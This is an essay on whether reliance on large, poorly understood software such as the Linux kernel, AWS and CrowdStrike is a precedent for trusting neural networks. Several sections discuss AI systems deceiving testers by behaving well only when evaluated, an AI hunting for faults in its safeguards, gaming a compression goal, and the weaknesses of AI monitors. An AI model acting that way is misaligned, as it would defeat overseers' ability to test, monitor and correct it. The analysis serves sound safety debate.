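# Large software systems that nobody fully understands, and what their record implies for neural networks

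## What it means that nobody understands a large software system

The Linux kernel is the core program of the Linux operating system. It divides processor time and memory among other programs and operates disks, network cards and screens for them. Version 7.3, released on 18 October 2026, has 41,019,555 lines of text, according to Phoronix's *Linux 7.4 Merge Window Saw Nearly 20k Commits*. About 31 million are code, and the rest are comments and blank lines. Linuxiac's *Linux Kernel 7.3 Is Out with New FailFS, Scheduler Changes, and More* reports that 3,021 developers contributed to that version, 807 of them for the first time.

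Nobody understands all of a large operating system, or all of the software behind banks, telephone networks and airliners. People now argue that if society can rely on operating systems that no one fully understands, perhaps it can rely on neural networks that no one understands either. Whether that follows depends a good deal on what "understands" means.

Just reading the kernel, at one line per second for eight hours a day, would take about 1,075 working days, or a little over four years. Meanwhile, the code keeps changing. Desde Linux's *Kernel Linux 7.3* counts more than 940,000 lines added and about 300,000 removed, across nearly 15,000 files, in the two months before the release. Reading only the additions at the same speed would take about 33 of the roughly 43 working days in two months. That would leave ten days per version for the existing code, which would then take about eighteen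 years to read.

Some of this code is easier to understand than its size suggests. IlSoftware.it's *Linux 7.2 supera 43 milioni di righe* attributes 6.35 million lines of the previous version to the drivers for AMD graphics chips, and much of that is machine-generated tables of hardware definitions with no logic in them. (The same article puts that earlier version at 43.9 million lines in total, more than Phoronix finds in its successor, so all such totals are rough.) Without the AMD drivers, well over twenty million lines of code remain. A person who had read every line would still have to know how they affect one another. The previous version's more than 108,000 files form nearly six billion pairs, and although most pairs have nothing to do with each other, the reader would have to know which ones do.

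### Kinds of understanding

Whole-system understanding means that one person or team can explain and predict the behaviour of the entire system. Nobody has this for Linux. Part-by-part understanding, which is much weaker, means that for each component, somebody understands it or once did. Linux developers divide their work along these lines, with each maintainer responsible for one area of the code and for reviewing changes to it. Even this takes constant effort. Open Source Watch's *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever* reports that Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the networking code, described the networking maintainers as "completely overwhelmed" by the volume of changes for version 7.3.

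A person can also know how a part works without knowing what it is for. Version 7.3 introduced failfs, a small file system in which operations on files fail. Somebody who read its code without knowing its purpose could follow every step and would probably report it as broken. Its purpose is to limit the damage a program can do if it misbehaves. A program inside failfs can no longer look up files by their full names, and can reach only what it already has open or can find from there.

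Predicting what a thing will do is another ability, and it often doesn't require knowing how the thing works inside. Most drivers know what the brake pedal does but could not draw the hydraulics. Engineers deliberately rely on this. Newberry (2007), in *Engineers and Technological Literacy*, describes how they prefer components that are complicated inside and simple outside, because they can treat each one as a black box. They need to know what goes in and what comes out at the interface, but how the box turns one into the other is "somebody else's problem". This works as long as the box behaves as its makers described, but when it stops doing so, somebody needs to understand the inside.

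### The telephone

In his 1994 book *Designing Engineers*, Louis Bucciarelli, an engineering professor at MIT, describes encountering these distinctions at a conference on technological literacy. A sociologist had surveyed the public and announced that fewer than 20 percent of people knew how their telephone works. Bucciarelli wondered whether he did. He could dial, and he could picture a diaphragm driving a coil back and forth in a magnetic field. But he wondered whether he or the sociologist knew how the network routes a long-distance call, how it suppresses echo, how rival companies share the same lines, or what repair crews do at the top of the pole. He concluded, in a passage that Newberry quotes, that "there is no single individual alone who knows" how all the ingredients work together.

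He responded by changing what counts as knowing. As Surfing Complexity's *Active knowledge* (2023) recounts, he proposed that knowing how a telephone works means knowing how to do something with it, according to one's needs and responsibilities. A caller easily meets this standard. The standard is much higher for an engineer responsible for keeping the telephone system working, who has to be able to find out why it failed.

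In *Nobody knows how the whole system works*, a February 2026 post on Surfing Complexity, the software engineer Lorin Hochstein discusses the telephone alongside a newer dispute over AI-written programs, paraphrasing three participants. Simon Wardley, a writer on business strategy, thinks it is dangerous to build things without understanding the underlying mechanism. Adam Jacob, a software entrepreneur, thinks AI is too useful to give up, even though it takes programmers further from that mechanism. Bruce Perens, a veteran of the open-source movement, thinks that what Wardley fears has in a sense already happened, because programmers rely on processors and operating systems that they misunderstand in fundamental ways.

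Hochstein thinks that all of them, including Bucciarelli, are right. He describes what happens when somebody types a web address and presses enter, from the signal the key sends to the operating system, to how the Wi-Fi radio encodes data, to the transistors in the chip. He doubts that anyone understands every level. Brendan Gregg, a former colleague of his at Netflix, used to ask job candidates deeper and deeper questions until they ran out of answers, to see whether they would admit it or bluff. Hochstein concludes that knowledge of complex technology "will always be partial, at best". He thinks AI will make this worse, but that engineers have lived with it for a long time.

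This description is hard to dispute, but a reader commenting under the post gives a reason not to be reassured by it. (The comment links to a LinkedIn post by Wardley, and another reader takes Wardley to be its author.) The commenter argues that no one person ever needed to understand the entire chain. An executive who never looks at code relies on engineering managers who used to write it and on senior developers who check the work of junior ones, so comprehension exists somewhere along the chain "or is at least notionally recoverable". The commenter worries that developers who let an AI write their code have begun to delegate the comprehension as well, which would leave nobody in the chain who has it.

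The comment seems right that the examples show technologies nobody understands as a whole, but whose parts somebody does understand. Somebody designed the echo suppressor, and somebody worked out how the Wi-Fi radio should encode its data.

### Naur on where a program's understanding lives

That argument relies heavily on "notionally recoverable", a claim the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur had doubted forty years earlier. In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' heads, and that the program text and documentation are by-products. He took this sense of "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory can do a thing well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

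A programmer who has the theory of a program, in Naur's sense, can say what each part of its text corresponds to in the outside world, explain why that part is the way it is, and fit in a requested change by seeing how it resembles what the program already does. Naur rested his case largely on the last of these abilities. He held that people cannot write down rules for judging such similarities, any more than they can write down how they recognise a face or a tune, and so no documentation can hold the whole theory.

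He offered two cases as evidence. In the first, group A had written a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions a computer can run. Group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group B had the full annotated text and a good deal of written design discussion, and could ask group A for advice. In several major cases, group B proposed additions that would have wrecked the compiler's structure. These proposals ignored facilities the compiler already had, which the documentation discussed at length. The members of group A saw the trouble instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing design. Later, other programmers took over group B's compiler without any help from group A. About ten years on, a member of group A found that the original structure was still visible but that a mass of shapeless additions had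 made it useless.

The second case was a system of about 200,000 lines of code that monitored industrial production. The producer's programmers who installed it and traced its faults had worked on it full time for years, since its design. They relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated code, and could not think of any further documentation that would help them. The customers' programmers had the documentation and full guidance from the producer, but regularly got stuck on problems that the producer's programmers solved easily.

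Naur concluded that a program is alive while a team that has its theory stays in charge of it, and dies when that team dissolves. In his view, newcomers can keep it alive only by working closely with people who already have the theory, much as a student learns an instrument. He called rebuilding the theory from documentation alone "strictly impossible", and advised a new team to throw a dead program away and solve the problem afresh.

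A second comment on Surfing Complexity also seems to support Naur. The commenter joined a team in 1977 that was building an all-digital telephone switch. The team had planned an elegant, layered design but could not fit a century of telephone practice into it, so it borrowed a veteran telephone engineer named George. Programmers went to his office all day to describe an odd sequence of signals between two pieces of equipment and ask what should happen next. George would think for a while, or look in his binders, and tell them.

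None of this is strong statistical evidence. Naur complained that nobody had tested programming methods by controlled experiment, and his own two cases weren't controlled experiments either. "Strictly impossible" also goes further than the cases do. They show that documents convey less than a program's authors can, but not that documents convey too little to work with. Naur conceded that entirely dead programs are probably rare. Still, the second of his systems had less than a hundredth as much code as Linux has now, and more than a quarter of the contributors to Linux 7.3 were newcomers. If he was even roughly right, people have to keep passing on their understanding of each part of a large system, and some of that understanding will be missing at any given time.

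In his account, a dead program may keep running and producing useful results. Its death shows only when somebody asks for a change and nobody can make it intelligently. A working program is therefore poor evidence that anyone understands it, which matters especially for the argument about AI.

### Bugs, faults and safeguards

A program that runs well may also contain unnoticed bugs, which are mistakes that make it behave incorrectly. Suppose a programmer forgets about 29 February when writing a payroll system. The system pays everyone correctly until the next leap year. Until then, the bug is a latent fault, a defect that has not yet caused a visible failure. If an attacker can use a latent fault to make the system do something its owners forbid, the fault is a vulnerability. For example, Desde Linux explains that version 7.3 of Linux restricts ordinary programs' access to the kernel's encryption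 functions by default because of vulnerabilities that allowed changes to the copies of files that the kernel keeps in memory.

To say that a program does "something other than what it should", people need a specification, a statement of what the system must do. Refusing to open a file is correct in failfs and a bug in an ordinary file system, and nobody can tell which from the code alone. An interlock is a safeguard, often in hardware, that blocks a dangerous action whatever the controlling software commands. For example, the door switch of a microwave oven cuts the power when the door opens, even if a fault in the timer program calls for another minute of cooking. The switch's designer needs a clear idea of what must never happen but doesn't need to understand the timer program.

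### How a neural network is trained

A neural network is a program too, but people write only a small part of it. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes how researchers make a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots. They set up a long chain of simple arithmetic operations that takes in numbers standing for words. The output also depends on other numbers, called parameters or weights. There may be billions or even trillions of these, and nobody knows how to choose good values for them, so the researchers start with random ones.

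Training then adjusts the weights. The network receives a snippet of text, say "the cat sat on the", and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. If the next word in the original text is "mat", an algorithm calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would have made "mat" more probable, and moves the weight a little in that direction. In symbols, a weight w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w. Here L measures how badly the network predicted the word (usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that word), ∂L/∂w is the rate at which that error changes with the weight, and η is a small step size. This happens trillions of times. No person picks the value of any particular weight or records a reason for it.

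The makers of a neural network can print out every weight and, for any given prompt, record every activation, meaning the output of each internal component. Quanta Magazine compares this to having a perfect map of someone's brain and an electrode on every neuron. People call the network opaque because they can't use these numbers to explain what it does or predict how it will respond to a new prompt.

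*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, contrasts neural networks with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's engineers could have explained what every number in it meant and predicted with some confidence how changing one would affect the program's behavior. On this account, knowing a network's arithmetic doesn't provide the same understanding, because it is knowledge at the wrong level. Similarly, a true answer in terms of quantum fields wouldn't help someone who asks how a car's differential works, because they want to know about the gears.

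Researchers can explain some of what a neural network does. By December 2024 the laboratory Transluce had found, after the fact, part of the reason why a small model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, said that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Some of the components most active during the answer were ones the researchers had already linked to the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses, and 9.11 does come after 9.9 in a calendar or a Bible. When they suppressed those components, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky, who saw the demonstration, applauded it but noted that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program. Nobody has ever had a theory, in Naur's sense, of most of a network's weights, so there is no such theory to pass on or lose.

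The understanding requirement is the claim that people cannot make a superhuman AI safe unless they understand how it works inside. The claim does not imply that understanding would be enough. If Anyone Builds It calls understanding enormously helpful for getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend, but "not a full solution". Large software may be a counterexample to the requirement, because people already trust their savings and their lives to systems that nobody fully understands.

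## Three readings of the software record and where they part

In January 2024 David Manheim, an AI policy researcher, published a post called *AI Is Not Software*. Readers pushed back, and a few weeks later he tried again in *Technologies and Terminology*, adopting one critic's wording that an AI system is software in something like the way a human being is chemistry. The human body is chemistry, but when someone says they work in chemistry, we don't expect them to be a doctor.

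If AI is a kind of software, decades of experience with systems too large to understand are evidence about AI. Some people read that experience as a precedent, because engineers made software reliable without fully understanding it. Others read it as a warning, because software still has many flaws. Manheim and others deny that it is a precedent, because people wrote and understood the parts of those systems.

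### Software as a precedent

In the discussion under the post, Manheim wrote that no one understands the massive lists of numbers that make up a language model. A commenter, apparently Gerald Monroe, replied that no one "understands" complex software and hardware systems either. Even a little bug can take weeks to isolate, with several specialists on the call, and engineers never find the cause of some rare, intermittent bugs. So they use black-box methods, running the system and counting how often it fails, because they can't learn that from the design. The commenter thought that these methods "apply mostly unchanged to AI".

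The commenter acknowledged one major difference, that several AI systems might conspire to fail at the same time. Suppose two AI systems check every action that a third one proposes, and each misses one dangerous action in a thousand. If their misses are independent, both will miss only one dangerous action in a million. If they share a blind spot, the rate may stay at one in a thousand. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it can happen without any conspiracy. The commenter proposed breaking complex AI systems into simpler ones that fail independently, much as programmers split up a tangled program. Manheim granted that this might solve some of the problem, but predicted that nobody would understand the simpler pieces either.

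The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect only limited help from training a model to behave well or from having a person approve everything it does. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they put more trust in methods from older fields. Under the principle of least privilege, a program can reach only what its task requires. A circuit breaker stops a system automatically when some measurement crosses a safety threshold. Designers can also make actions reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor think such methods have worked for traditional software and are "equally applicable to AI".

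None of these methods requires anyone to read a network's weights. An AI agent that pays invoices could have access to a single account with a small balance, and a ten-line program could freeze the account after the third payment in an hour. The owners would need to know what they want to prevent, but not why the agent chose any given payment.

Many of the defences in the essay are outside the AI. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the person asking is a marketer or a fraudster, so Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on spam filters, browser warnings and staff training to stop the fraud. They would also rely on outside defences for AI systems that act against their makers' intentions.

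The essay also argues that organisations give a system power over important decisions only after it has done well in less important ones. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. AI companies make a similar argument for iterative deployment, which means releasing one model after another and making corrections along the way.

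Put together, the argument runs:

1. No one understands complex software systems, and people have made many of them reliable anyway.
2. They did so by testing, monitoring, limiting what each part can do, and repairing what broke.
3. These methods work from outside the system, so they are "equally applicable to AI".
4. AI systems will have to perform reliably in less critical contexts before anyone trusts them with consequential decisions, so people will have time to apply the methods.
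5. Therefore people can make AI safe without first understanding how it works inside.

No one person makes this whole argument. The commenter supplies the first premise, and Narayanan and Kapoor supply the fourth. Narayanan and Kapoor also hedge the conclusion in two ways. They count the ability to examine a model's internals among the defenders' advantages, though they note that its value depends on how much people invest in researching it. They also doubt that AI will become meaningfully more capable than people who work with AI. The understanding requirement is a claim about superhuman AI, so they are questioning whether such AI will exist more than they are refuting the requirement.

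The third premise is weakest on repair. Anyone can count failures from the outside, but finding and fixing a fault usually takes somebody who knows the part that contains it.

Deception is a problem for the fourth premise. A system that behaves well because it is being tested would pass each stage and gain more power each time. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but call it "a mere engineering problem", which better detection can address. Another critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), objects that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from claiming that AI's effects arrive gradually to claiming that AI is continuous with past technologies. Gradual effects would give engineers time to make repairs, but wouldn't show that they know how to make them.

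### Software as a warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw nearly the opposite lesson in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the book, reports that they compare controlling a superhuman AI to three kinds of engineering that leave little room for error: space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security. Security defences have to hold in every unusual case that an intelligent adversary might exploit. Safeguards on a superhuman AI would have to meet the same standard, with the AI itself as a possible adversary.

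Yudkowsky's page *AI safety mindset*, which he and others last updated in 2017, explains why security is so hard. A bridge builder needs to find one design d that works, ∃d W(d), while a security engineer needs a design d that resists every attack a that opponents can think of, ∃d ∀a R(d, a). A thousand failed attacks are some evidence that a design is secure, but the next one may succeed.

The page illustrates this with an imaginary machine that performs a dangerous action if it receives the right password. Its builder has proved mathematically that the program can't act without the password and that it replies only "Yep" or "Nope". The machine sits in a fortress, and the password is 20 random characters long. A cryptographer still expects to extract the password easily. The program compares a guess with the true password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so a guess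 with the right first character takes slightly longer to reject. The attacker tries each possible first character many times, keeps the slowest, and moves on to the second.

There are 26²⁰ possible passwords of 20 lower-case letters, or about 2 × 10²⁸. The attacker needs only about 26 × 20 = 520 different guesses. Repeating each one two thousand times to average out the noise brings the total to about a million tries. The builder understood every line of the program and had proved true things about it, but nobody had thought to ask how long it took to run.

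Real development teams usually know far less about their programs. *Security Mindset*, a post on more than twenty years of security failures, says that with heroic effort, teams can sometimes get their tests to run 95 percent of the code. A test that runs a line on one input shows little about what the line does on others.

The warning, then, is this:

1. People understand the parts of ordinary software, and intelligent adversaries still find exploitable faults in it.
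2. AI systems are "grown, not crafted", so their makers understand them much less well and will find it harder to remove the faults.
3. A superhuman AI would be better than any human attacker at finding faults in the safeguards around it.
4. Therefore making such an AI safe is "not surmountable with anything like humanity's current level of knowledge and skill".

The third premise matters only if the AI looks for faults. Yudkowsky concedes that an AI wouldn't be an adversary if everything went right, but calls that a large "if". He also thinks a powerful search for good outcomes can find holes without hostility. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber once suggested that the goal of compressing its sensory data better would lead an AI to do science and make art, since both involve finding patterns. But such an AI could do much better by building devices that encrypt endless streams of zeros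 and then reveal the key. An encrypted stream looks like noise and won't compress until the key is revealed, when it shrinks to almost nothing, which counts as a huge improvement. An AI would need only to be good at pursuing Schmidhuber's goal to find this hole in it.

A commenter on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* questions what the record of insecure software shows. The commenter, who had worked for a firm that helped companies detect identity theft, notes that thieves already have most people's credit card details, yet few people lose much, and banks can reimburse them. Companies could spend more on security, but perhaps they have sensibly decided not to. If so, some of the holes in today's software exist because companies chose not to spend more on closing them, and those holes aren't evidence that people are unable to do better. This weakens the first premise somewhat,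 but it is less reassuring about systems whose failures can't be compensated with money.

### Software as no precedent

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, denies that older software resembles AI. A video game character says a line of dialogue because a human programmed it to, but nobody can say precisely why a language model summarising a financial document chose one word over another. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology".

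*If Anyone Builds It*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, contrasts neural networks with Deep Blue, whose builders, it says, wouldn't have put a gear in the machine without knowing what it did. Manheim makes the point about software generally. In every large project, some individuals understand at least large sections of the software, and he thinks developers couldn't build it otherwise. Deep learning has no such requirement, because training will produce a working network whether or not anybody understands the result.

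This gives a shorter argument:

1. Ordinary software does what it does because humans programmed it, and for each large section there are people who understand it.
2. That understanding "is necessary for development".
3. Neural networks are grown, and nobody needs to understand any large section of one in order to make it.
4. Therefore the success of ordinary software doesn't show that people can make a system safe when they understand none of its parts.

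This conclusion takes away a reason for confidence in AI without giving a reason to expect disaster. Amodei wrote that he would bet strongly on researchers being able to diagnose problems inside even very advanced models within five to ten years. But he worries that powerful AI might come first, and he considers it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work".

Amodei draws the contrast between code and networks a little too sharply. Ordinary bugs also make programs do things nobody intended, and Naur's dead programs run even though nobody understands them. In a footnote, Amodei lists other systems that people understand in principle but not in detail, such as economies and the development of the brain. So people have relied before on things they couldn't explain. But even a dead program once had authors who could have explained it, and economies aren't machines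 that engineers build and then promise to control. Code and networks still differ, but the word "unprecedented" needs some qualification.

### From the easier case to the harder one

Yudkowsky and Soares use software both as a warning about neural networks and as a contrast to them. These uses seem to conflict. If networks are so unlike software that we can learn nothing about them from its successes, it is unclear why we could learn anything from its failures.

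They can hold both views by arguing from the easier case to the harder one. People can't fully secure software, even though they wrote it and understand its parts. Networks are harder to secure because nobody understands their parts, so people won't be able to secure them either. The successes of software don't carry over in the same way, just as lifting 50 kilograms doesn't show that you can lift 80.

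This argument works only if neural networks are at least as hard to deal with as software in every way that matters. Networks are harder to understand than code, but they might tolerate faults better, so people who can't prevent failures in software might still be able to prevent them in networks.

Suppose that a written program has 100 latent faults, each with a 1 in 10 chance of causing a serious failure while the program is in use. The expected number of serious failures is 100 × 1/10 = 10. Suppose that a network has 1,000 faults, because nobody could inspect it, but that the rest of the network usually compensates for each, so that the chance is only 1 in 1,000. Then the expected number is 1. The network has ten times as many faults and a tenth as many failures. (The numbers are invented. If each of the network's faults were as dangerous as the program's, the expected number would be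 100.)

So the argument from the easier case to the harder one fails if networks tolerate faults enough better than code does. Quintin Pope, in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, is among those who dispute applying the security mindset to AI. But the calculation above assumes that faults turn up by chance, while an attacker can search for the one fault they need. A network could therefore be very robust against accidents and still be easy to break on purpose.

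People who treat software as a precedent for neural networks have to show that networks are no worse than code in any respect that software's successes depended on. If those successes depended on people who understood the parts, networks would need greater tolerance of faults, or some other safeguard, to make up for the loss of that understanding.

### Six questions

Most of the disagreement comes down to six questions, which the engineering record can help to answer.

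1. How much understanding did the successes of software rest on? If engineers mostly got by with counting failures and restarting machines, their methods should work on networks. If they relied on somebody who could open up the faulty part and explain it, there is nobody to call when the faulty part is a network.

2. How rare must failure be, and can tests show that it is that rare? A shop can put up with a website that breaks once a month, and can measure this within a year. Some failures of AI might have to be so rare that no test of reasonable length could tell an adequate system from an inadequate one.

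3. Do the safeguards stand outside the opaque part? A microwave oven's door switch does. Among the safeguards that Narayanan and Kapoor list are language models that judge whether proposed actions are safe, and a judge of that kind is as opaque as the system it judges.

4. Does anything search for the faults? Suppose that a program accepts any 64-bit number and fails on exactly one of them. Random testing at a million numbers per second would take about 585,000 years, on average, to hit it. For ordinary users, the program is as good as perfect. An attacker who can read the code might find the number in an afternoon, and so might an AI with a reason to look.

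5. Do networks resemble code where it matters? Understanding is one respect in which they might differ, and tolerance of faults is another. It also matters whether people can repair one behaviour of a network without disturbing others, as they often can with a program.

6. Can people survive the failure and correct its cause? Banks can refund a stolen payment and then change the system that let it through. This is a recoverable failure, and much of the case for learning by repair assumes that failures are of this kind. Yudkowsky and Soares think that the first serious failure of a superhuman AI would leave nobody to do the repairing.

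## How operating systems and online services are kept working

A program can run well even when nobody understands it, so we learn more about how much understanding it needs by looking at how people change it. Suppose a Linux laptop sometimes crashes when it wakes from sleep. A developer traces the crash to the Wi-Fi chip's driver and writes a twenty-line fix. To do this, she has to understand what the faulty code does when the laptop wakes and which of its assumptions fails. No procedure could do that for her, but at each later step a procedure reduces how much someone needs to understand.

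### One change to the Linux kernel

The developer posts her fix to a mailing list, where other developers look for mistakes. If they find none, the maintainer of the wireless drivers adds it to his own copy of the kernel. The networking maintainer collects changes from that copy, and Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, collects them from the networking maintainer. The Linux kernel documentation's *How the development process works* calls this a "chain of trust". Only Torvalds can put a change into the official version, but he personally chose just 112 of the more than 9,500 changes in one earlier release. The reviewers and the first maintainer need to understand the driver, while Torvalds mostly needs to know whose judgement he can rely on.

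The fix also goes into linux-next, a trial version that combines everything the maintainers plan to submit for the next release. Suppose somebody else has changed a function that the fix calls. Each change works by itself, but the two won't compile together. An automated build finds the conflict, even though neither developer had heard of the other. Because of linux-next, people don't have to anticipate most such conflicts.

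For about two weeks, Torvalds accepts new work, at a rate of nearly 1,000 changes a day. He then publishes a release candidate, a trial version of the finished kernel, about once a week for the next six to ten weeks, while developers should submit only fixes. They judge whether the kernel is ready mainly by the list of regressions, meaning things that worked in earlier versions and no longer do. This list partly makes up for the lack of a complete specification, because a user whose printer worked last month can report that it has stopped working without knowing what the kernel is supposed to do.

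Nor do developers need to know why a change is bad in order to remove it. If one of 13,000 changes broke the printer, they can test the version halfway through the sequence, see which half contains the culprit, and divide that half again. Since 2¹⁴ is 16,384, fourteen tests are enough. (This procedure, called bisection, needs a test that gives the same result every time.)

Most versions of the Linux kernel are released with a handful of known regressions. According to the kernel documentation, delaying a release to fix them eventually makes matters worse, because the changes waiting for the next version pile up and bring more regressions. After the release, a separate stable team issues updates with corrections. It accepts a fix only if the bug is significant and the fix is already in the main kernel. Version 5.2 received 21 of these updates in about three months.

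### Random testing by syzbot

Programs use system calls to make the kernel do things, such as open a file. Syzkaller, a tool that appeared in 2015, makes system calls in strange orders with strange values and records which parts of the kernel's code they reach. When a sequence reaches code that earlier sequences missed, syzkaller keeps it and tries variations on it. Google's syzbot runs syzkaller continuously on fresh builds of the kernel and emails developers about the bugs it finds. *Syzbot BoF* (Nogikh, Potapenko and colleagues, 2025) counts more than 13,500 reports since 2017.

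Syzbot detects crashes, hangs and misuse of memory in the Linux kernel. These are faults in almost any program, so syzbot can find them without a description of what each part of the kernel is for. It is probably the best example in Linux of the black-box methods that some people want to apply to AI, and it clearly works. But if a file system returned last week's version of a document instead of today's, nothing would crash, and syzbot would probably miss the error.

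Finding a bug is much easier to automate than fixing it. *syzbot automated kernel testing*, a set of slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference, marks discovery and reporting as automatic, but sorting the reports, debugging, writing a test and writing the fix as "still on the developer". Syzbot does use bisection to look for the change behind a bug, but *Syzbot 7 years of continuous kernel fuzzing* (2023), slides from the same conference, notes that this finds the change that "surfaced the bug" and not the one that caused it. If a function has always been faulty and a new feature calls it for the first time, bisection will identify the change that added the feature.

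Developers don't fix bugs as fast as syzbot reports them. Vyukov (2019), in *syzbot update and open problems*, counted 2,281 reported bugs, of which developers had fixed 1,523, or two-thirds. For the first eight months of 2024, Nogikh, Potapenko and colleagues, in *Syzbot BoF (LPC'24)*, give 1,479 reports and 530 fixes, or just over a third. The gap appears to have grown, though the two ratios aren't strictly comparable, since developers may have fixed some of the 2024 bugs after August. Syzbot also closes some bugs without a fix, when they stop occurring and it can no longer reproduce them.

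In July 2026, two Linux kernel developers argued about which bugs are worth fixing, in a mailing-list thread called *Policy regarding linux-next only changes*. Theodore Tso wrote that the bugs he sees require things like administrator privileges or maliciously corrupted file systems, and suggested that syzbot, an automated kernel tester, could help people be more selective about which ones to fix. Tetsuo Handa replied that a minor bug in one module can hide critical bugs in others, for example by repeatedly crashing the kernel before the test can reach them.

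Google's engineers now also test some changes before maintainers accept them. One engineer tested a patch of Handa's this way, running eight virtual machines for three hours, and found nothing new. Handa thought this was far too little testing, since syzbot had needed more than a month on linux-next in his case. More computers would make longer tests easier to run, but they would help less with the unfixed bugs, which need people who understand the relevant code.

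### One change to an online service

A company that runs an online service has an advantage over the Linux developers because it controls the servers. It can install a change on a few of them and remove it within minutes. Suppose programmers at an online shop rewrite the code that calculates delivery charges. A colleague reviews the new code and automated tests run it on sample orders, much as for Linux. The shop then makes a staged release, installing the new code on perhaps 1 percent of its servers.

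CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes the staged rollout that the security company adopted after its July 2024 outage. A change goes first to a small "canary" group and then to successively larger rings of machines. At each ring the company waits, collects measurements, and rolls the change back if they look bad. The people watching the measurements can do this without knowing what is wrong with the new code, because restoring the old code usually ends the trouble. They do need to know which measurements matter, such as the number of failed orders.

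How well canary servers expose a fault in new code depends on the fault. If the new code makes 1 order in 100 fail, and the canary servers handle 10,000 orders in an hour, about 100 will fail and somebody will notice. If it makes 1 order in a million fail, the expected number of failures in that hour is 0.01, so there will most likely be none. If it undercharges everyone by a penny, no order fails, and only somebody who knows the correct charge can tell.

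Many services set a target for how much failure they will accept. A target of 99.99 percent availability allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year. Engineers call this allowance an error budget. They can release changes quickly until they use it up, and then they slow down and work on reliability. They don't have to predict which change will fail. But they count all minutes of failure roughly equally, which makes sense only if the service recovers afterwards.

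After a serious failure, engineers write a review of what happened. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, has committed to publishing one after any event with broad and significant customer impact. Internally it calls its reviews Corrections of Error. Craig Howard, an engineer on AWS's DynamoDB database, has read many of them. In a conference talk that Kazuya transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, he said the worst ones record that there was a bug and that somebody should fix it and add a test for it. He learns little from these because the next bug will be different. He would rather read how to build a system so that an undiscovered bug does less harm. Writing that kind of review takes more understanding than any other step in running the service.

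### Three outages

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor runs inside the Windows kernel and looks for signs of attack, using files of patterns that the company regularly sends it. In February 2024, the company released a version of the sensor that could check a new kind of activity. The definition of the new check listed 21 pieces of information, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm for five months because every pattern had a wildcard in the 21st position. A wildcard accepts anything, so the sensor never needed to look up the missing value. The company's 12 automated test cases also used wildcards there.

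CrowdStrike released a new pattern file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). One pattern in the file set a specific criterion for the 21st value. A program that checks such files approved it because the program also assumed there would be 21 values. When the sensor tried to read the 21st, it read memory it should not have accessed, and Windows crashed.

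CrowdStrike had sent out the file without a staged release. More than 8 million Windows machines began restarting repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. They often couldn't run long enough to download a fix. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), more than 97 percent of sensors were back online after five days and about 99 percent after ten.

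A canary group would almost certainly have caught the bad file, since machines crashed soon after receiving it. But it wouldn't have caught the fault in the February sensor, which had already run on customers' machines for months, through several successful pattern updates.

The AWS outage of October 2025 began in a system that keeps the internet addresses of DynamoDB up to date. One program, the Planner, keeps producing new lists of addresses, called plans. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. AWS runs three so that the system keeps going if one fails. The timeline in AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), with illustrative plan numbers added, goes like this:

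1. One Enactor starts to apply plan 110, after checking that it is newer than the plan in force. It then falls far behind, because it repeatedly fails to get its turn to make updates.
2. A second Enactor applies plan 145 and starts deleting very old plans.
3. The slow Enactor, whose check is now out of date, replaces plan 145 with plan 110.
4. The second Enactor deletes plan 110 for being very old. It is the plan in force, so DynamoDB now has no addresses at all.

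Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which program acts first. The Enactors should still have been able to install a newer plan. But AWS had also made them save a pointer to the previous plan each time, so that operators could recover more easily by rolling back. Howard explained in his talk that the previous plan no longer existed and the code couldn't handle a pointer to nothing, so the Enactors couldn't install a newer plan.

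The failure began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers traced it to the missing addresses within 50 minutes and restored them by 2:25 a.m., and customers could connect again by 2:40. The outage lasted 172 minutes, which is more than three years' worth of the downtime that a 99.99 percent availability target allows.

By then the trouble had spread to EC2, which rents out virtual servers. EC2's management software had lost track of many physical machines while it couldn't reach DynamoDB. When it tried to register them all again, there were so many that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. The engineers limited the incoming work and restarted some of the management programs, which cleared the queues. Later, new servers went into use before their network settings arrived. Health checks then began automatically removing working equipment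 from service, until engineers disabled the removals. The main disruption ended at 2:20 p.m., more than fourteen hours after it started.

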